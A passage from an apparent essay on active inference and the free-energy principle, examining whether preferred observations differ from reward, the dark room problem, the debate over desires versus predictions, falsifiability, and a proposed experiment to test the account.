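The subtraction matters if the animal can end the sequence early. With the original rewards, it never loses by continuing. But every log probability here is negative, so each further step lowers its total and it should stop at once. A theorist can avoid this by counting "it is over" as an outcome with its own preferred probability and comparing plans of equal length. The translation can also fail if there are infinitely many possible observations, because an agent can be indifferent among all of them,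 but no probability distribution gives infinitely many outcomes the same positive probability.

It makes no difference if the reward depends on how the agent reached a state, because one can redefine the state to include the previous state and action and attach the reward to this larger state, as Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*.

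Supporters of active inference accept much of this. Sajid and colleagues write that the distinction between preferred outcomes and reward is "in one sense" false, because one can read a reward function as a log preference or the reverse. According to Torresan and colleagues, researchers who test active-inference agents on standard reinforcement-learning tasks commonly treat the task's reward signal as the agent's preferred observation.

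Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, extend the translation from single steps to whole plans. In reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation defines a state's value as the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows. Shin and colleagues derive an equation of nearly the same form for expected free energy, with the signs reversed because the agent minimizes it. They also propose a way to learn an agent's preferred distribution from an expert's behaviour, which they present as a new approach to inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward function is inferred from such behaviour.

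Sajid and colleagues still see a difference. A reward maximizer tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas an agent that matches a preferred distribution divides its time among states in proportion to their probabilities, like the lizard that basks, feeds and wanders. This difference comes from the rest of expected free energy, since pragmatic value alone would keep the lizard basking all day. Sajid and colleagues also mention reinforcement-learning algorithms that match a target distribution, so matching is not unique to active inference.

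### What a reward on outcomes leaves out

Consider an agent that can observe only two things, a red light or a green light, and prefers them equally, so that $p^* = (0.5, 0.5)$. It has three options:

| What the agent forecasts | Average surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red for certain | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Red or green, depending on a coin toss | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
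| Red or green, depending on a hidden state that the light reveals | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The agent prefers the last option because it learns something. No reward on the lights can reproduce this preference. The agent expects red and green with equal probability from both the coin and the hidden state, so any reward $r(o)$ on a single observation has the same average for both, whether or not it is related to $\ln p^*$.

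The result depends on treating the coin toss as noise. In the simplest models that Da Costa and colleagues analyse, the agent observes every state directly, so red and green are themselves states and the ambiguity term disappears. Expected free energy is then only the divergence from the preferred distribution, and the coin also scores 0. Such an agent favours an even mixture of red and green whatever causes it, which is the preference for variety discussed earlier.

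Sajid and colleagues isolated the effect of the information term in a simulation by removing the reward signal. They compared an active-inference agent with two kinds of reinforcement learner on a frozen lake, a standard grid task. The active-inference agent still sought information about its surroundings, while an agent that used Q-learning, which learns the value of actions by trial and error, did not. The other reinforcement learner, which had a Bayesian model of the lake, behaved much like the active-inference agent, so exploring without reward does not require active inference.

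### Reward for what the agent believes

A critic can reply that the reward need not depend on observations. Engineers model an agent that can't see everything as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a standard POMDP, each hidden state carries a reward, and the reward for an uncertain belief is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) describes this as a requirement that the reward be linear in the belief. Curiosity for its own sake does not fit this rule. If knowing that there is food outside is worth 0, and knowing that there is none is also worth 0, then a belief that gives each an even chance must be worth 0. An agent that wanted to know would have to value the even belief below 0.

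According to Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Araya-López and colleagues removed this restriction in 2010 by letting the reward depend on the belief in other ways. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) explains the advantage: rewards on states deal with uncertainty only indirectly, while a reward on the belief can make reducing uncertainty a goal. The one-step reward that Shin and colleagues derive is of this kind. In the notation used here it is

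$$r = \ln p^*(o) + \ln\frac{q(s \mid o,\pi)}{q(s \mid \pi)}.$$

The second term is large when the observation makes the agent much more confident of the true hidden state. The light that reveals a hidden state raises the agent's confidence from 0.5 to 1, so the term is 0.69 nats and exactly offsets the light's surprisal. The term is zero for the coin. It is also zero if the agent looks again and sees the same light while the hidden state hasn't changed, so the term cannot be a reward that depends only on the light.

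Cooper and Velasquez prove that minimizing expected free energy gives the same choices as maximizing a reward equal to the task's ordinary reward plus the expected information gain. Their proof covers problems with a limited number of steps, no discounting of later rewards, and observations that do not change what is observed. A medical scan meets the last condition, but a biopsy does not, because it removes tissue.

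So the charge succeeds for these problems if "reward" can depend on what the agent believes, but not if it means only a number attached to each observation. The wider meaning makes the charge less damaging, though, because a belief-dependent reward can favour either certainty or ignorance. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) gives one for becoming confident of a visitor's location, and also discusses problems in which the agent has to gather information while preserving someone's privacy. If almost any aim counts as maximizing reward, it is unsurprising that minimizing expected free energy does too, and the critic has a triviality problem like the one facing defenders of surprise minimization. Expected free energy is a more specific proposal, because it specifies which function of the belief to reward and how much weight to give it.

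### How much reward is a bit of knowledge worth?

An agent that seeks both reward and information must weigh one against the other. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) explicitly gives information a weight $\lambda$ and ordinary reward a weight $1-\lambda$. Active inference appears to need no such parameter, because it measures pragmatic and epistemic value in the same unit, the nat. Cooper and Velasquez argue that this fixes the weight of information at 1, without tuning.

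The scale of the preferences determines how much that weight of 1 is worth. Da Costa and colleagues turn a reward $R(o)$ into preferences with

$$p^*(o) \propto e^{\beta R(o)},$$

where $\beta$ expresses how strongly the agent wants the rewarding outcomes. Leaving out a constant, the agent then maximizes $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R]$ plus its information gain, so a nat of information is worth $1/\beta$ units of reward. A $\beta$ of 9 gives the same choices as a $\lambda$ of 0.1.

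This can decide whether an agent leaves a dark room. The creature that had never looked outside gave darkness a preferred probability of 0.5 and "food" and "no food" 0.25 each, and its two options tied. If a designer keeps the same order of preference but makes the preferences weaker or stronger, the tie breaks:

| $\beta$ | Preferred probability of darkness | Of "food" and of "no food" | Expected free energy of staying | Of leaving |
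|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 each | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 each | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 each | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The creature with weak preferences goes out to look, while the one with strong preferences stays in the dark. If they maximized only expected reward, both would stay, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action a reward maximizer chooses. A preferred distribution therefore specifies how much the agent cares about outcomes compared with knowledge, which an ordinary reward function does not.

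Sajid and colleagues say that active inference has no parameter for weighing reward against curiosity, but that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. The second point matters more, because a theorist who chooses how precise to make these preferences also chooses how curious the agent will be.

Cooper and Velasquez try to avoid this choice by using each task's rewards directly instead of converting them into preferred probabilities. But the agent's behaviour still depends on the units of reward. In one of their tasks, the best of four slot machines pays 10 and the others pay 1. Inspecting a machine costs 0.5 and gives the right result 80 per cent of the time. With an information weight of 1, the agent chose the best machine in 87.3 per cent of rounds and earned 6.27 on average. With a weight of 100, it made about 12 inspections per round and chose the best machine 99.8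 per cent of the time, but earned only 3.78. If Cooper and Velasquez had recorded the same payments in hundreds, so that the best machine paid 0.1, the agent would have behaved this way with the supposedly untuned weight of 1.

### Curiosity as a means to reward

An agent that cares only about ordinary reward may also gather information before it acts. In the tiger problem, another of Cooper and Velasquez's tests, the agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the other. Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Agents that planned six steps ahead listened because the penalty for a mistake was so large, and they chose correctly about 99.5 per cent of the time, with or without a reward for information.

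With the slot machines, the reward for information did help. The curious agent chose the best machine 87.3 per cent of the time and earned 6.27, while an agent rewarded only with payments chose it 69.6 per cent of the time and earned 5.65. But both agents planned only two steps ahead. A series of inspections can be worth more than it costs even when the benefit comes later than that, and the reward for information partly makes up for the agent's failure to plan that far. An agent that could plan through the final round, using only ordinary reward, would by definition earn at least as much as any other.

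The results are therefore good evidence that curiosity is a useful shortcut, and weaker evidence that an agent should value knowledge for its own sake. The shortcut doesn't always increase reward. Cooper and Velasquez claim that their untuned weight matches or outperforms planning for reward over the same number of steps. But in a simulated inspection of eight components, it raised diagnostic accuracy from 73.0 to 87.9 per cent and lowered total reward from −17.85 to −20.60.

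A reward theorist can answer the dark room problem much as defenders of surprise minimization do. A hungry animal could leave the room to look for food because knowing where food is will help it eat. If it plans far enough ahead, it doesn't need to value knowledge for its own sake. Ordinary reward is less able to explain an animal that keeps exploring when nothing it could find would be useful, and the two theories differ in that case.

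### When active inference maximizes reward

Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active-inference agent does what a reward maximizer would do. They assume the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the preferred distribution concentrates on the most rewarding states, and the agent gives up less and less reward for a nat of information. In the limit, a sequence of actions that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. If several sequences tie for the most reward, the agent chooses the one that leaves its future states most varied, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

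An active-inference agent with such preferences can still plan badly. The standard kind compares fixed sequences of actions, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximizes reward only when it plans a single step ahead. Suppose a traveller can take a bus that gets home 70 per cent of the time, or walk to a station where the train home is equally likely to leave from platform 1 or platform 2, and a board shows which. The fixed plans "station, then platform 1" and "station, then platform 2" each work half the time, so a traveller who compares only fixed plans takes the bus. Walking to the station and reading the board before choosing a platform would always get the traveller home.

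A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, solves this by working out what the agent would do in each situation it might reach, starting from the last decision and working back to the first. Da Costa and colleagues prove that with extremely sharp preferences the scheme is the same as backward induction, a standard method for maximizing reward, and that it works for any finite number of steps.

Reward maximization is thus a limiting case of active inference, which supports the view that active inference is the more general theory. It also supports the critics, because in this limit the preferred distribution only identifies the most rewarding states, and Da Costa and colleagues construct that distribution from a reward function. An agent with milder preferences can differ from a reward maximizer, but its preferences may still come entirely from reward.

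### Is value a kind of evidence?

Defenders prefer to explain reward in terms of probability. In the 2012 article *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague propose that value is evidence. On this view, an outcome is valuable to an agent because it is probable under the agent's model, so an agent that seeks valuable outcomes gathers evidence for its model.

Sajid and colleagues support this approach by arguing that the usual definition of reward is circular. If a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour, people go to a café because coffee is rewarding, and we know coffee is rewarding because they go to the café. They add that in active inference the value of an outcome depends on the creature that observes it, not on the environment, so one animal can value what another avoids, and the same animal can value different things at different times.

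The complaint about circularity applies equally to preferred observations if the only evidence for them is what people do. For example, someone goes to the café because they expect to drink coffee, and we know they expect it because they go. Reward doesn't have to come from the environment either, since a theorist can give two animals different reward functions. To explain reward by probability, defenders of surprise minimization need a way to find the probabilities without first looking at what the agent pursues.

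One way to set the preferred probabilities is to count how often the agent, or its kind, is in each state. The theory then does more than rename reward, because it claims that agents seek the states they are most often in, but this claim often looks false. Sims quotes cases from Gershman and Daw that illustrate the problem, including that of a poor woman with a winning lottery ticket. If wealth has a frequency of one in a million among people like her, its surprisal is 13.8 nats, while that of remaining poor is almost zero. To minimize surprise, she should throw the ticket away. A defender can get the right behaviour by giving wealth a high preferred probability, but that probability is no longer a frequency.

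Decision theory separates how likely an outcome is (its probability) from how good it is for the agent (its utility). Sajid and colleagues obtain preferred probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing utilities, as in the formula above. In the lottery ticket example, the formula gives wealth a high probability because the woman wants it. Utility explains the probability here, so the claim that value is evidence reverses the order of explanation.

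The claim is more plausible for body temperature, since a physiologist can measure its usual range without watching what people do. But even this measurement has to come from healthy people, and choosing them already requires some idea of which states are good for people. In a famine, a survey would find that low blood sugar is common, but nobody would conclude that people were trying to keep theirs low.

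### Does optimism presuppose desire?

The philosophical version of the charge is that the theory brings back desires under the name of optimism. Van de Cruys and colleagues call beliefs and desires "an elusive and degenerate duality" and hope to replace both with predictions. Sun and Firestone reply that to be optimistic is to predict that what you want will happen, so nobody can say which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the agent wants. In their example, an ascetic's optimistic prediction for the day might be solitary meditation, while most people's would be a feast with friends, because they want different things. They argue that optimism can get an agent out of a dark room only by "smuggling in desires after all".

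A defender might call a prediction optimistic if its fulfilment would have helped the agent's ancestors survive and reproduce. Sun and Firestone reject this definition because the ascetic turns down much of what would have helped her ancestors do so. Their objection is sound if the definition applies to each prediction separately. It is weaker against the theory that people evolved a general capacity to acquire goals from their culture, but a defender of that theory must still explain why the ascetic acquired her goal and her neighbour did not.

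Defenders would do better to drop the word "preferred". A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room is at 17, and it doesn't need a further desire to explain why 20 is favourable. In the same way, the ascetic's brain may simply assign meditation a high probability and protect that prediction from revision. Fisher and Hohwy similarly observe that the mechanism works the same way for gloomy expectations. If so, Sun and Firestone are wrong that the prediction must depend on a separate desire.

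But the protected prediction now does what a desire does. Suppose the ascetic also predicts rain. If the day is dry, she changes her mind about the weather, but if the house is noisy, she looks for somewhere quiet to meditate. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit: a belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire calls for a change in the world. The thermostat's set point has the same direction of fit as a desire, even if we call it a prediction of 20 degrees.

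Sun and Firestone ask what the theory adds if it needs all the desires that psychologists already attributed to people. If the brain does move the arm by predicting signals from the muscles, the theory would still add a discovery about how desires lead to movement. But explaining how desires work would not show that there are no desires.

### Two versions of predictive processing

Junker and colleagues argue that participants in the dispute over desire have mixed up two theories. In the optimistic version of predictive processing, an agent acts because it firmly predicts a favourable outcome. In the preference version, which they trace to the introduction of expected free energy in 2015, the agent compares the outcomes it forecasts for each plan with the outcomes it prefers.

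| | Optimistic version | Preference version |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to action | A precise prediction that the agent's present observations contradict | A comparison of forecast and preferred outcomes |
| What protects a goal from contrary evidence | The precision of the prediction | The agent stores its preferences separately and does not update them as it updates its forecasts |
| How a dieter refuses cake | She firmly predicts that she will not eat it | She can predict that the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still choose the plan that fits her diet |
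| Status of desires | Predictions replace them | Preferred outcomes play their part |

In the standard models of the preference version, one matrix holds the probability of each observation in each state, a second holds how states change under the agent's actions, and a third holds the preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues treat these preferences as desires because the agent judges plans against them and because they don't depend on what it believes about the structure of its world. "Desire" here has a broad sense that includes hunger and thirst but also judgments such as a chess player's view that a position is good.

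Some defenders reject this description. According to the textbook Friston co-wrote, which Junker and colleagues quote, preferring a plan only means believing that one will carry it out and observe what follows. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means only a probability distribution, which has no direction of fit of its own. Whether it works as a belief or a desire depends on how the agent uses it. This seems right. A spreadsheet can list both a bank balance and a savings goal as numbers, but a new bank statement should change only the balance.

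The optimistic version has considerable difficulty explaining choices with only one kind of state. Its defenders can say that someone chose an option because the prediction of that option was more precise. But if the choice is the only evidence of that precision, they are inferring what the person prefers from what the person does. People could then never act against their strongest desire, though many philosophers think they sometimes do.

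The preference version can explain more, but it has no satisfactory theory of where preferences come from. Junker and colleagues point out that people can tell after one bite whether they like a new dish, and that some preferences, such as the aversion to pain, seem to be innate. An agent that learned its preferences by counting what it had eaten could not learn from one bite which foods it liked, because a bite of something delicious and a bite of something disgusting add the same amount to the count. It would also need a signal that one tastes better than the other. Junker and colleagues see no reason why the preference version could not adopt a theory of value learning from reinforcement learning, but it would then explicitly include reward.

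Junker and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a dilemma between parsimony and completeness. Choosing completeness means accepting desires, which need not trouble someone who wants a good model of planning but is a serious loss for anyone who was attracted to the theory because it promised to do without them. A defender can correctly say that one kind of mathematics describes both beliefs and desires, but the same is true of ordinary Bayesian decision theory.

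Accepting desires may still leave the explanation incomplete. Some philosophers treat intentions as a separate kind of state, partly because people can stick to a plan that conflicts with their desires. Junker and colleagues consider identifying an intention with the plan the agent selects. But the agent selects it by combining forecasts with preferences, so this would reduce intentions to beliefs and desires, which those philosophers reject. Junker and colleagues leave the question open.

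### Can the free-energy principle remove desires?

One last defence starts from the free-energy principle rather than the brain. If every system that persists minimizes free energy, perhaps that is all these systems do, and goals and rewards are only convenient ways to describe it. Philosophers call this the desert landscape view, because so little exists if it is true. Junker and colleagues report that Friston has at least sometimes endorsed it, while Clark resists it.

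In their view, whether the principle rules out desires depends on what it claims. If it claimed that persisting systems work by a mechanism that minimizes free energy and leaves no room for desires, it would rule them out. But if it claims only that one can describe such systems as if they minimized free energy, it allows any mechanism that produces the right behaviour. Rocks, drops of oil and people might all fit that description while working in completely different ways, some of which could involve desires.

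The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it can't show that a person has no desires, just as saying that a falling stone minimizes its potential energy doesn't reveal what the stone is made of. Junker and colleagues add that the preference version doesn't depend on the principle, because variational free energy concerns observations the agent already has, while expected free energy concerns observations its plans might bring. A theorist can therefore use expected free energy to model how someone decides to leave a dark room without taking a position on how rocks behave.

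## Could the account turn out to be wrong?

To predict whether someone will leave a dark room, a theorist has to know what the person expects or prefers. If the only evidence for this is what the person does, the explanation fits any outcome. This is one side of the dilemma Thornton described in 2012, and Sun and Firestone think psychologists have faced the same problem before, with a different principle.

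### Self-reinforcement and self-prediction

The behaviorist B. F. Skinner tried to explain everything people do by reinforcement, roughly the rewards that follow an action and make it more likely. In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky listed ordinary activities that nobody seems to reward, such as children imitating cars and aeroplanes, and people of all ages talking to themselves or making music alone. Skinner's explanation was "self-reinforcement", meaning that people talk to themselves because it feels rewarding. Chomsky replied that this is either false, since talking to oneself may not be rewarding, or trivially true, since one can say the same about anything a person does.

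Sun and Firestone question the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger. They say it may be false, because it is doubtful that people have predictions about how long they stay in dark rooms. But if the theorist credits people with whatever prediction matches their behaviour, then no behaviour could count against the claim. They quote a real example of this kind of explanation, Allen and Friston's suggestion that the brain has a prior that "brains don't like to be alone".

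A theorist who sets an agent's preferences after observing its behaviour can make the model fit very different behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is an option's expected free energy, as many active-inference agents do. If a person leaves the dark room on 80 per cent of occasions, the theorist can match this rate by choosing preferences that make the expected free energy of leaving 1.39 nats lower than that of staying. If the person leaves on 20 per cent of occasions, the theorist can choose preferences that make it 1.39 nats higher.

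The comparison with Skinner does not discredit every appeal to reinforcement or prediction. An experimenter who gives a rat food for pressing a lever can test whether the food keeps the rat pressing by withholding it, and the claim could prove false. Skinner's explanation became empty where people could identify the reinforcer only from the behaviour. An appeal to self-prediction is likewise empty only where there is no other evidence for the prediction.

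### The framework defence

Seth and colleagues reply that the free-energy principle is a framework, not a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Citing the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, they say its value lies in the testable hypotheses it keeps generating. They mention models of eye movements, reinforcement learning, and the biases in what an agent learns about its world.

In their rejoinder, Sun and Firestone call this "a little too clever". They write that reinforcement wasn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the thesis that it explains all human behaviour could be false, and the same goes for prediction. They also complain that neither group of defenders says what evidence should lower anyone's confidence. Skinner at least had a motive for redescribing behaviour in his terms, because he thought talk of inner mental states was unscientific. Sun and Firestone ask why anyone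 should prefer the free-energy principle's description to others if it only redescribes what psychologists already know.

Defenders of the principle are right that a bad model need not discredit the framework behind it. But if failed models don't count against the principle, successful ones can't count for it. A good model of eye movements is then no evidence that people leave dark rooms to minimize free energy. Lakatos's standard is also stricter than it may sound, because he asked whether a research programme predicted new facts or only adjusted to facts that others had found.

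Bayesian rational analysis, a neighbouring approach, explains behaviour as the best possible inference in a given environment. *Meeting in the Dark Room* (Fink and Zednik, 2017) describes how, when people fall short of the best inference, researchers regularly change their assumptions about the environment until the model fits. Fink and Zednik think rational analysis could help solve the dark room problem. It could, but only if researchers fix their assumptions about the environment before they see whether anyone leaves the room.

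### Expectations with independent support

Jakob Hohwy accepts that the free-energy principle invites just-so stories but notes that evolutionary theory does too. A scientist once made up an evolutionary explanation of why gentlemen prefer blondes, and some readers took the hoax seriously. Nobody gave up evolution because of it, since the detailed evidence for evolution is so strong. Hohwy admits that the free-energy principle has far less evidence. He advises explaining behaviour only by expectations supported by independent evidence. For example, experiments indicate that people expect light to come roughly from above, objects to move fairly slowly and other people to be looking at them. A researcher who has measured one of these expectations can use it to predict what people will see in a new experiment, and the prediction can fail.

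This is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but so far it works mainly for perception. For example, an expectation about light changes how a shaded disc looks. Defenders still need evidence for an expectation that makes a person get up and leave a dark room. Hohwy also says the whole principle would be refuted if the signals descending through the brain's hierarchy turned out to carry no expectations about precision. That is a definite commitment, but a person whose brain has these signals could still leave dark rooms because they are unrewarding.

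Van de Cruys and colleagues hope to get an organism's initial expectations from biology. They write that specifying an organism's body, nervous system and niche also gives it expectations about the states in which it can survive. Everything else, including how the organism acts and revises its expectations, must then follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

Nobody has done this for a human being, but a strict version of the account would be easy to test. If people expected only what keeps them alive and never learned new goals, they should be content in the Homeostatic Room. Van de Cruys and colleagues avoid this prediction by allowing that people can learn new goals, so a test of their version depends on what a person could have learned.

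The learning rule alone doesn't determine whether an agent learns to stay in a dark room or to leave it. Sajid and colleagues count an agent that learns its own preferences as successful if it settles on a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to it. By this standard, an agent that learned to stay would do as well as one that learned to leave. With a record of the agent's experience, a theorist could predict which it would learn to do, but no such record exists for a human adult.

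### Is wanting any less circular?

Van de Cruys and colleagues also reply that their critics' explanations can be just as uninformative. A traditional psychologist might say that people give to charity because they want to act charitably, which is no more informative than saying that they predict they will. They add that traditional theories tend to assume a fixed list of universal goals, such as status and autonomy, whereas their own theory includes an account of how people learn their goals.

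A one-line explanation that cites beliefs and desires can fit any behavior, but it becomes testable when someone measures or changes the beliefs and desires separately. For example, donors who want a good reputation should give less when nobody will know, and donors who want to help should give less when they learn that the charity wastes its money. An experimenter can test both predictions, and either explanation can fail. Predictive processing can be tested in the same way if it keeps forecasts and preferences separate, because an experimenter can then change the forecast without changing the preferences. This is harder in the version with only one kind of state.

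A theory of how people learn their goals would improve on a fixed list of goals, though reinforcement learning also provides one. Even if the traditional explanation were equally uninformative, that would not make the surprise-minimization account informative. Traditional psychologists also claim less, since they never promised to explain perception, action and motivation with a single principle.

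### An idealized principle

In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein allows that the free-energy principle might avoid the dark room problem, but only as a highly idealized model that is "literally false to the world". One of his objections is that an organism can exist without being well adapted, for instance if a change in its environment makes it sterile. Natural selection also requires reproduction, and Klein knows of very little in the free-energy principle about that. An animal alone in a safe room with plenty of food might survive for years without leaving offspring.

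In his unpublished letter, Klein argues more broadly that even a mathematically exact description of a phenomenon does not show that anyone has found the mechanism that produces it. He draws a lesson from Chomsky, who came to accept after the dispute with Skinner that a theory of syntax must not only describe the permissible transformations but also fit the biology that makes language possible.

Idealization isn't a fault in itself. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, but they know when friction matters and roughly how much difference it will make. Defenders of the free-energy principle would need a similar account of when real animals depart from it. Klein's conclusion is partly hopeful. He thinks real animals may have many kinds of motivational states, all consistent with the idealized principle. But then we can't tell from the principle whether hunger, boredom or an expectation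 gets a person out of the room.

### Too many free parameters

Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, leave the free-energy principle aside and ask whether predictive processing is testable. They distinguish two ways a theory can fail. It may have counterexamples, which are real phenomena it does not predict, or it may allow "incorrect models", which describe things that cannot happen. They class the dark room problem as a counterexample, and they think counterexamples prove little, since no theory of the mind explains everything. They consider allowing incorrect models a more serious failing.

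The main example comes from vision. Supporters of predictive processing have explained why the brain has separate visual pathways for what an object is and where it is. They argue that knowing what something is does not tell you where it is, so a brain that mirrors the structure of the world should deal with the two separately. But in 2021 Pitcher and Ungerleider described a third pathway, which handles moving bodies and facial expressions. Supporters can easily add "who" to "what" and "where", but they had not predicted a third pathway. In smell, an object's identity and location are just as independent, yet the two pathways divide the work differently, with one for sensing the environment and one for finding a mate.

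Some versions of the theory exclude more than others. In the broadest version, cognition requires a model that the system corrects in response to its errors. A female cricket that walks towards a male's song probably needs no model of what causes the sound, so she looks like a counterexample. But a theorist can make her fit the theory by relabelling the incoming signal as an error and the outgoing one as a prediction. In the hierarchical version, which is more definite, the brain has separate units for predictions and errors at each level. Neuroscientists can check this, and Miłkowski and Litwin accept that it makes the theory falsifiable in principle. They object that this version still places no meaningful limits on behaviour.

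The complete class theorem is a result in statistics about which decision rules cannot be improved upon. Friston and colleagues interpret it to mean that any behaviour is approximately optimal under some set of prior preferences. They treat this as an advantage because they can describe any behaviour, however strange, by the preferences that would make it optimal. Miłkowski and Litwin doubt that the theorem implies quite so much, but say that modellers work as if it did. They conclude that predictive processing is currently a modelling tool with an unlimited number of adjustable parameters.

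*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* gets its agent out of the dark room by reversing the sign of a single parameter. Theorists can adjust theories of reward about as freely, because they can always find a reward that makes one isolated choice the best. Having to fit a second choice with the same numbers constrains both kinds of theory.

### The experimental record

*Predict this* (Samara, 2026) reports that recent reviews find mixed support for predictive coding and active inference, partly because vague terms make several of the claims hard to falsify. Samara gives the example of two explanations of anxiety: anxious people may have overly precise expectations of threatening bodily states, or they may give too little precision to the signals from their bodies. If anxious people do worse at a task of sensing their own heartbeat, supporters of either explanation can cite the result as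 evidence. To distinguish between the explanations, a researcher could change people's expectations in one experiment and the quality of the signal in another, then compare the effects.

Samara asks researchers to state in advance what the brain is predicting, how they will measure error, which kind of uncertainty matters, how the error should fall, and what result would favour a rival explanation. Tabas and von Kriegstein met these conditions in 2024, when they tested whether the auditory system's expectations come from repeated sounds, from instructions or from both. Responses at several levels fitted a combination of the two. Samara also cites a less encouraging 2025 study by den Ouden and colleagues, who found little evidence that cues about which striped pattern was likely to appear changed the brain's electrical response to it.

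*Prediction in action* reviews work on planning, decisions and movement and judges the support for active inference to be fragmentary, because most studies were not designed to separate the theory from its competitors. The review lists predictions it considers unique to active inference, including that goal-directed action relies on optimistic prior beliefs and that people choose the more informative of two equally useful options. The second is less distinctive than the review suggests, since a theory that adds a reward for information also predicts it.

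Two preprints reach much harsher verdicts. *Against predictive processing* recommends that neuroscientists abandon the framework, and *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* claims that the free-energy principle has produced no new, testable predictions except those that theorists fitted to the facts afterwards. The second claim seems too strong if one counts the predictions of active inference, several of which are specific enough to be proved wrong. The more common problem is that few experiments have tested these predictions against those of a serious rival theory. Friston remains confident, and in *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) argue that predictive coding brings theory close to experiment by generating hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology. These hypotheses concern how the brain makes sense of its input, so even if they are confirmed, they will only indirectly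 help explain why anyone leaves a dark room.

### A test that could fail

A direct test would measure a person's preferences in one task, then use those same measurements, unadjusted, to predict when the person will leave a dull but safe place in a second task.

In the first task, people could choose how to spend ten minutes: in a quiet, dim room, or listening to one of two familiar recordings, one of jazz and one of piano music. Suppose they choose the quiet room over either recording two times out of three and like the recordings equally. They also choose between a recording they can name and a mystery recording, which is one of the same two, picked earlier by a coin toss. The probability of leaving the quiet room is

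$$P(\text{leave}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma\,(G_{\text{leave}} - G_{\text{stay}})}},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly choices depend on differences in expected free energy. The mystery recording offers ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, so how often people pick it determines $\gamma$. If they pick it two times out of three, $\gamma$ is 1, and the preferred probabilities are 0.5 for quiet and 0.25 for each recording.

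In the second task, the same people sit in the quiet room. A bell rings every ten minutes, and they can then stay or leave to hear a recording. If they compare only the next ten minutes each time, the model gives these predictions:

| Mystery recording chosen over a known one (first task) | $\gamma$ | Average stay if they know what is playing outside | Average stay if it is a mystery |
|---|---|---|---|
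| 50% | Close to 0 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 67% | 1 | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 2 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

Nothing in the model can be adjusted to fit the second task. If people who chose the mystery recording 67 per cent of the time then stayed just as long whether or not they knew what was playing, the model would be wrong.

The model also predicts that people are equally likely to leave at every bell, which seems doubtful, since most people would probably get restless. A defender could reply that people don't expect long silences. But that expectation would have to come from the first task, for example from choices between shorter and longer quiet sessions.

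Researchers would also need to state beforehand how far ahead people plan and whether the coin toss counts as a hidden state or as noise, which offers no information. Otherwise, they could adjust these assumptions to fit the results. They could repeat the first task at the end to check that preferences had not changed. If the prediction succeeded, the explanation would have passed a test it could have failed, but the result would not show that preferred observations differ from reward.

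Samara supports the principle behind this test, writing that models whose settings carry over between tasks would provide stronger evidence than models refitted to each result. Of the experiments on dull surroundings described earlier, the shock study by Wilson and colleagues comes closest to such a test, because the students said beforehand whether they would pay to avoid a shock. A model based only on that answer would have made the wrong prediction for students who said they would pay but shocked themselves anyway. But Wilson and colleagues did not measure how much the students valued information, and the students had to stay in the room.
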